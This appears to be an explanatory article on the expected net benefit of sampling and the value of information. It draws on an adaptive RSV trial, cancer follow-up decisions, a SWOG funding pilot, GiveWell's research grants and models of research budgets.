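### Recalculating ENBS at each stage

In a trial simulated from scratch, the analyst sets the true answer and can count how often the design reaches it. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* reports such a simulation for two ways of protecting babies in Australia from respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of serious lung infections: giving the baby antibodies, which costs A$590, and vaccinating the mother during pregnancy, which costs A$330.

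In the model, each RSV infection that needs medical attention counts as a loss of A$5,200. The vaccine saves A$260 per baby compared with antibodies, so it is the better choice if the risk of such an infection is less than five percentage points higher. The decision affects 300,000 births a year for 15 years, and every baby receives antibodies until the trial ends.

The trial costs A$1 million to set up and A$2,000 for each mother-baby pair. It recruits 500 pairs a year, up to a total of 2,000, and follows each baby for a year, so 1,000 pairs have joined by the first analysis. Before the trial starts, the ENBS of running it until that analysis is about A$120 million, compared with A$3 million for setup and recruitment. At each analysis, the team recalculates the ENBS of continuing to the next one and stops recruiting if it is zero or less.

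The starting figure is probably too high, because the prior treats the risks under the two strategies as unrelated when a bad RSV season would raise both. Linking them would make a large difference between the strategies less likely and so reduce the value of looking for one.

The study simulated 10,000 trials in each of two scenarios:

| True risk with antibodies | True risk with vaccine | Better choice | Average number recruited | Trials that chose correctly |
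|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | Antibodies | 1,538 | 93.5% |
| 10% | 12% | Vaccine | 1,205 | 97.0% |

In both scenarios the better choice is worth A$156 per birth, or about A$47 million a year. The trials differ in length because antibodies are the current practice. If antibodies are better, babies lose nothing while the trial continues, and another 500 participants cost only A$1 million. If the vaccine is better, each year of waiting costs about A$47 million in missed benefits. In one simulated trial of the vaccine scenario, the ENBS of continuing was already −A$77 million at the first analysis.

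The success rates apply only to these two scenarios, both three percentage points from the break-even difference of five points. If the true difference were closer to break-even, the trial would choose correctly less often, although its mistakes would also cost less. The study deliberately did not compare the trial with a conventional design, so it doesn't show how much the ability to stop adds.

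The rule is quick because it values only the next batch of data, as if the trial had to end there. Leaving out the option to continue if the results are still unclear makes ENBS too low and can stop a trial too soon. The invented trial would never start if it were judged only on its first 50 patients per arm, although a trial with 250 per arm is well worth its cost.

Looking two stages ahead raised the RSV trial's starting ENBS from A$121 million to A$142 million, but the calculation took about three days instead of a few seconds. For each possible result at the next analysis, the computer has to simulate all the results that might follow, so each extra stage multiplies the work by the number of simulated results. The two calculations led to the same decisions in the one trial per scenario for which the study ran both.

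The team can use less demanding safeguards. If even perfect information would not justify continuing, it can stop without considering later stages. Otherwise, it can calculate ENBS for several sizes of the next stage and choose the best, which would keep the invented trial from stopping just because the first 50 patients alone would be unprofitable. The boundary used for the British trials avoids the problem altogether, but it requires normally distributed net benefits and a simpler economic model.

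### How long to follow patients

For new cancer drugs, the question is often how long to keep following the patients already in a trial. According to *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data*, NICE appraised 229 new cancer drugs between 2011 and 2022, and in 69% of cases fewer than half of the trial's patients had died, so the rest of the survival curve was extrapolated.

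Vervaart and colleagues simulated two trials, each with 200 patients per arm and one year of follow-up. The risk of death rose over time in one and fell in the other. They fitted four standard survival curves to each trial's data. In the trial with rising risk, the four curves fitted the first year almost equally well, but their estimates of average survival on the new treatment ranged from 51 to 110 months. Further follow-up would help show which curve was right, so allowing for all four raised the EVSI of another year from about 4.3 to 7.5 months of life per patient.

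Some of that increase is artificial. Two of the four curves cannot represent a risk that keeps rising, yet they received almost as much weight as the others because the weights were based on statistical fit. A doctor who knew how the disease progressed might have ruled them out without more data.

The best length of follow-up depends on whether new patients get the treatment while the trial continues. In the journal version of *An Efficient Method for Computing Expected Value of Sample Information*, the best extension was 22 to 23 months if the health service approved the treatment at once and could reverse the decision later, and 14 to 17 months if it withheld approval until the results came in. These figures replace the preprint's 47 to 50 months and 20 to 24 months.

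In the trial with rising risk, the best extension of follow-up is about two years. Five new patients need treatment each month for ten years, and each month of follow-up costs the equivalent of five months of life. After 12 more months of follow-up, 540 patients remain to benefit, and the net gain is about 4,000 months of life. After 24 months, 480 patients remain, but the advice for each is more reliable, so the net gain rises to about 4,110. After 36 months, only 420 remain, and the net gain falls to about 3,790. Withholding approval loses much more than follow-up costs, because five patients a month miss a treatment expected to give each of them 10.6 more months of life.

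*Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* applies the method to a real decision about pembrolizumab plus axitinib, a drug combination for advanced kidney cancer. When NICE appraised it, only 18% of the 861 patients in the main trial had died. At an assumed price that made the combination only just cost-effective, the analysis found that the best course was to approve it and review the decision after another 18 months of follow-up. The company had already planned to continue the trial for 31 months.

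Small changes in the assumptions changed the advice. If reversing an approval took six months longer than expected, withholding the drugs until the new data arrived was better. If the price of pembrolizumab fell by half, approving them was better even if the decision could never be reversed. The main analysis assumed that the health service would certainly stop paying for the drugs if the later results were bad, but the Netherlands, Belgium and Germany have all had trouble withdrawing funding from conditionally approved drugs.

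## What happened when funders used the estimates

None of these recalculations determined whether a study went ahead. SWOG, a cancer research network funded by the US National Cancer Institute, tried giving such estimates to the people who choose its trials. *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review* (Carlson, Kim and colleagues, 2018) describes what happened.

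### Nine cancer trials, scored twice

SWOG's executive committee scores each proposed trial from 1 (best) to 5 and sends the strongest to the Institute for possible funding. Between February 2015 and December 2016, its members scored nine proposals, saw an estimate of what each trial's results would be worth over ten years, and scored the proposals again. The estimates, calculated with the EVSI approach, ranged from −$2.1 billion to $16.46 billion.

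| Type of cancer | Patients in trial | Estimated value ($ billion) | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal | 102 | −2.1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Gastric | 219 | −1.1 | 2.50 | 3.40 |
| Colorectal | 86 | −1.1 | 2.22 | 2.50 |
| Breast | 1,000 | −0.07 | 2.50 | 2.56 |
| Breast | 60 | −0.03 | 2.88 | 3.38 |
| Pancreatic | 132 | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.83 |
| Breast | 276 | 2.4 | 2.75 | 2.88 |
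| Bladder | 616 | 2.4 | 2.75 | 2.50 |
| Unknown origin | 600 | 16.46 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

Eight of the nine scores changed, seven of them for the worse. The gastric cancer trial fell from joint second to seventh, and the bladder cancer trial rose from joint fifth to joint first. But the committee did not reverse any approval or rejection, and the trial with by far the highest estimate kept the worst score.

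Carlson and colleagues found no significant association between the estimates and the changes in score. They name the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two scores for the same proposals and is a poor way to look for such an association. In the table, the scores of proposals with negative estimates worsened by an average of 0.55 points, and those of proposals with positive estimates by 0.05. The rank correlation between estimate and change is about −0.76, which would arise by chance roughly one time in fifty. If the estimates are per patient instead of for the whole population, the correlation is −0.57, which would arise by chance about one time in nine. The committee may therefore have taken some notice of the estimates, but nine proposals are too few to be sure.

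The pilot also had no control group that scored the proposals twice without seeing the estimates, so some or all of the changes might have happened anyway. Two of the four proposals with positive estimates got worse scores, which would make sense if members are more critical on a second look.

Of the twelve members who answered a survey at the end, 42% supported adding the estimates to the review process, 41% were neutral and 17% were opposed. Among the nine who also answered a survey at the start, the average importance they gave to a trial's economic value rose from 3.8 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. Carlson and colleagues report a similar result from an earlier British pilot, in which committees found the estimates interesting but did not change their decisions.

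### Why five estimates were negative

EVSI is normally at least zero, so the five negative estimates need explaining. The cost of the research is far too small to explain them, since a loss of $2.1 billion on a trial with 102 patients would be more than $20 million per participant.

The explanation is that doctors in the model adopt a new drug once it is likely enough to be better for patients, whatever its price, but the model counts the price when it adds up the consequences. The model leaves price out of doctors' decisions because Caroline Bennette, who helped develop it and describes it in her dissertation, found that most SWOG members wanted to judge treatments on health benefits alone, as American doctors often do. *Incorporating Stakeholder Preferences into the Development and Presentation of Value of Information* (Bennette, Basu and colleagues, 2014) describes the same choice.

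Suppose a drug adds 0.1 QALY and costs $40,000 more than the current treatment. At $150,000 per QALY, its net benefit is −$25,000 per patient. If a trial has a 40% chance of leading doctors to use the drug, its results are worth −$10,000 per future patient. If doctors weighed the price and no plausible result could justify it, they would never use the drug, and the trial would be worth zero.

Carlson and colleagues also calculated each trial's value from its clinical benefits alone, and all nine estimates were positive, from $0.13 billion to $16.53 billion. The negative estimates therefore all result from including costs, and Carlson and colleagues say that expensive drugs were often the main cause.

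SWOG's members disagreed about whether this should count against a trial. Some argued that drug prices were out of their control and often unknown before a trial began. Others told Bennette that ignoring costs would be "naïve and shortsighted". If doctors will prescribe the drug at that price, the negative estimate is a fair forecast of the trial's effect. But it is a weaker reason to reject the trial, because the same results could be valuable at a lower price.

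A treatment's price matters just as much when the payer considers it. Heaps and Gavan (2026), in *Value of information analyses for advanced cell therapies*, describe an Irish analysis of a lymphoma treatment that cost €301,762 per patient. At that price, the treatment had no chance of being cost-effective, so even perfect information was worth nothing. When the analysts assumed a lower price that made the treatment borderline cost-effective, EVPI rose to about €4 million over ten years.

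### How often funders do the calculation

Most published analyses do not go as far as calculating ENBS. *Interpretation of the Expected Value of Perfect Information and Research Recommendations* covers 86 health studies from 1990 to 2010 that calculated EVPI. Only seven also calculated EVSI, and few gave a figure for the cost of research. Even so, 66 recommended more research and 13 recommended against it.

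One of the 86 studies recommended more research based on an EVPI of £10.7 million, while another, with an EVPI of £10.76 million, did not. Both could be right, since one question may need a much more expensive trial than the other. But EVPI can only rule research out, so readers can't check either recommendation without an EVSI and the cost of the trial. Across all the studies, analysts were more likely than not to recommend research once EVPI passed about £1.5 million, as if they assumed a typical trial cost that much.

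Newer evidence suggests this has not changed much. Heaps and Gavan searched for studies of advanced cell therapies up to May 2025 and found three that estimated the value of further research, none of which calculated EVSI or ENBS. *Approaches to prioritising research for clinical trial networks*, a 2022 review, found that more than two thirds of the approaches that trial networks and funders used relied on interpretation and consensus, and only a small proportion were purely quantitative. According to *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information*, researchers who do estimate the value of a trial's information typically use the result to supplement a conventional sample size calculation.

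*Assessing the value for money, from a policy maker perspective* (2025) compares the expected net benefit of sampling for 24 possible trials of an online program to help people keep weight off. The analysts simulated 3,000 results for each design and estimated the expected value of sample information by regression, using a free web tool.

Difficulty is therefore no longer a good explanation for why these calculations are rare. According to PCORI, the US research institute that paid for the SWOG pilot, estimates in the pilot took less than a week instead of the usual several months. Carlson and colleagues think the remaining barriers are mainly cultural, but committees have some reason for caution. *Value of Information Choices that Influence Estimates* (Koffijberg, Rothery and colleagues, 2018) identifies 16 aspects of an analysis that can change its answer, including future prices and population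 size.

Some guidance avoids these choices by leaving out part of the calculation. Trial Forge, a project to make trials more efficient, advises researchers on when to test a way of recruiting or retaining participants, which is usually done in a small study inside a larger trial. *Update to Trial Forge Guidance 2* (Gkekas, Parker and colleagues, 2026) adds a criterion based on the number of extra participants per 1,000 that trials could recruit or keep if there were no uncertainty about a method. A method meets the criterion if this number is above the median for methods with the same purpose, which is 4.71 for recruitment and 3.72 for retention.

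One way of rewriting the information that trials give participants scores 10.76, which meets the criterion. Telephone reminders score zero because their entire 95% confidence interval shows a benefit and the method excludes values outside it. Only two studies support the reminders, and Gkekas and colleagues acknowledge that more research could still be worthwhile.

The criterion does not subtract the cost of a study, because Gkekas and colleagues wanted to avoid estimating costs for each country and putting a price on uncertainty. It only ranks uncertainties, so about half the methods will always be above the median, even if no further study is worth its cost. A funder could compare value with cost by making a few assumptions. If keeping one more participant is worth £100 and 100,000 people a year join trials that could use the rewritten information, removing the uncertainty would be worth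 about £108,000 a year. Trials would then have to use the results of a £1 million study for about a decade for it to have any chance of paying for itself.

### A rough version for any field

A funder without a detailed model can still make a rough estimate:

ENBS ≈ money or people affected × chance that the result changes the decision × average gain if it does − cost of the study

In the hiring example, the expected net benefit of the trial is the chance of a week without a sale times the loss the firm would then avoid, minus the trial's cost.

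GiveWell, a nonprofit that directs donations to global health and poverty programs, makes a similar calculation when it considers paying for research. In an example from Dan Brown's *How does research affect philanthropy?*, a study costs $2 million and has a 30% chance of improving GiveWell's opinion of a program. If that happens, GiveWell will move $10 million a year to the program for ten years. It would then expect the program to do 11 times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's benchmark, giving cash to very poor households. The money would otherwise go to programs that do 10 times as much good per dollar as cash.

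Moving the money would therefore add as much good each year as another $10 million in cash transfers. With a 30% chance of moving it, the expected gain is $3 million a year. Brown's figures imply a discount rate of about 4%, which makes ten years of this gain worth about $24.4 million today. Divided by the $2 million cost, that is about 12 times as much good per dollar as cash transfers.

The $24.4 million benefit is measured in the good done by cash transfers, so the study's $2 million cost must be converted to the same units before subtracting it. GiveWell could have spent that money on programs that do ten times as much good as cash, so the cost is equivalent to $20 million in cash transfers. The study's ENBS is then $4.4 million in the same units, about as much good as giving another $440,000 to the usual programs.

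If a positive result were certain, moving the money would be worth about $81 million, so the study breaks even when the chance of an update is 20/81, or about 25%. A funder who subtracted only the $2 million would put the break-even chance at 2.5% and approve almost any study. At 30%, the study is only just worth funding, and GiveWell would have to keep the money in the program for about eight years to recover the cost.

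### What two of GiveWell's studies changed

The example counts only good news, because GiveWell would not fund that program without the study. If GiveWell already planned to fund a program, only bad news could change that decision. GiveWell says in *How Do You Value Information?* that it is grateful for disappointing results, since it can move the money to something better. Brown describes one case of each kind.

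New Incentives gives parents in northern Nigeria small cash payments for having their children vaccinated. GiveWell paid $4 million for a randomized trial across 167 clinics, which found that the payments raised uptake of three vaccines by 14 to 21 percentage points. The effect on full vaccination was 1.7 times GiveWell's earlier best guess. GiveWell has since directed more than $120 million to the program, according to its *Lookback* (2025).

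The research cost more than the $4 million grant. GiveWell's *New Incentives — General Support (November 2017)* (2018) describes a separate grant of $5.9 million, mainly to keep the program running during the trial. If the alternative was ten times as good as cash, as in Brown's example, the two grants could have done as much good elsewhere as $99 million in cash transfers. GiveWell's estimate for New Incentives in 2020 was about 11 times cash. Compared with that alternative, moving $120 million to New Incentives would have gained the equivalent of $120 million in cash transfers, only a little more than the $99 million. This calculation counts the whole operating grant as a research cost, although the grant also paid for children to be vaccinated.

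By the end of 2024, GiveWell had doubled its estimate to about 22 times cash in the original three states. If that estimate applied to all the money, the gain would be more than $1.4 billion. But most of the increase came from a fall in the cost per child from about $39 to $18. GiveWell learned about that fall by expanding the program, not from the trial. In July 2025, GiveWell found an error in its estimate of the program's impact, though it still expected to conclude that its grants had prevented substantially more deaths than it had first projected.

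No Lean Season encouraged poor rural workers to migrate for work between harvests. GiveWell contributed $250,000 to a trial in 110 branches of a microfinance organization. The trial found no effect on migration in 2017 and a rise of 12 percentage points in 2018, compared with 22 to 40 points in earlier trials. GiveWell's estimate of the program's cost-effectiveness roughly halved and fell below its funding threshold. Without the trial, GiveWell would probably have given the program $5 million a year. If the program was actually 5 times as cost-effective as cash transfers, and the money went instead to programs that were 10 times as cost-effective, redirecting one year's funding added as much benefit as $25 million in cash transfers. That is ten times the benefit GiveWell's $250,000 would have produced in those other programs. Other funders paid for part of the trial, so the return on its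 full cost was lower.

Information can also affect a whole budget. GiveWell used to value preventing the death of a child under five 47 times as much as doubling one person's consumption for a year. After a survey of people like those its programs serve, it raised the figure to 100, which increases the estimated value of health programs relative to cash in every comparison.

GiveWell chose these cases, and successful studies make better examples than studies that changed nothing. *Valuing Information as a Philanthropic Funder* (Brown, Salisbury and Ball, 2025) also selects examples where research affected tens or hundreds of millions of dollars in later grants. To test the method, GiveWell would have to list every study it funded and check whether those it had given a 30% chance of changing its plans did so about 30% of the time. Such probabilities are hard to judge. GiveWell counted only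 8 of its 21 forecasts about New Incentives as accurate.

The number of cases is growing. In 2025, GiveWell made 18 grants, worth about $39 million, specifically to inform later decisions, according to GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 26*. One paid for a trial of delivering a diarrhea treatment door to door in Nigeria. In early results, distributors reached about 80% of households with young children, and GiveWell is considering whether to fund the program on a larger scale. Another paid for a survey of how much fortified flour people eat in six Indian cities, and GiveWell used the results in deciding to renew a grant.

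### How much of a budget should go to research

Brown estimates that 10 to 20% of GiveWell's funding goes to research and evaluation. Two models of how much a funder should spend on research produce very different results.

Nolan, Rokebrand and Rao estimated the uncertainty in GiveWell's figures for five charities. Suppose a dollar does U units of good at the charity that looks best today, and would do I units on average if the funder knew which was really best. Spending a share r of the budget to find out is worthwhile only if the remaining money does at least as much good as the whole budget would have done:

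(1 − r) × I ≥ U, so r can be at most 1 − U/I

In their model, perfect information would make each dollar about 12.7% more effective, which puts the ceiling on research spending at 11.25% of all the money that the information will guide. They suggest spending about a tenth of that, because real studies leave some uncertainty. If the results remained useful for ten years, the ceiling could be more than a full year's budget.

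Under another model, based on more than 300 million simulations, causes with at least $100 million to spend should initially put at least 52% of their annual spending into research. By the formula above, spending 52% on research is worthwhile only if it makes the remaining money at least 2.08 times as effective. Under Nolan and colleagues' estimates, choosing better among five known charities could not do that. Research can achieve this in the simulations because it can produce new interventions, and the funder can try many and fund the best.

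The answer then depends on how much new interventions vary. Suppose their value is normally distributed, with an average half that of the best existing one. If the standard deviation is 20% of the best existing one's value, the best of fifty new interventions will typically be about 0.95 times as good as the best existing one, and the search will have been wasted. If the standard deviation is 100%, the best of fifty will be about 2.75 times as good. Nolan and colleagues' figures show a smaller version of this effect. A single charity outside GiveWell's list, which treats and prevents childbirth injuries, had a ceiling of 17%, because it looked slightly worse than the best known charity but its value was much more uncertain.

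Heavy-tailed returns, in which a few interventions are far better than the rest, strengthen the case for a wide search. In simulations with budgets of at least $50 million, the favored plan included an average of about 111 research projects with heavy tails and 48 with a normal distribution. But about half the budget went to research in both cases, so heavy tails explain only part of the gap between the models. The larger difference is whether research can add new options.

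The simulations are probably too optimistic for global health. They gave equal weight to averages from 10% to 110% of the best existing intervention, so a typical new one was about 60% as good. Today's best programs were chosen from many that people have tried, and most new ideas may be much less than 60% as good. The 52% also applies to the combined spending of all funders of a cause. Where governments and companies already pay for a lot of research, a charity may do more good by spending most of its money on programs that research has already found.
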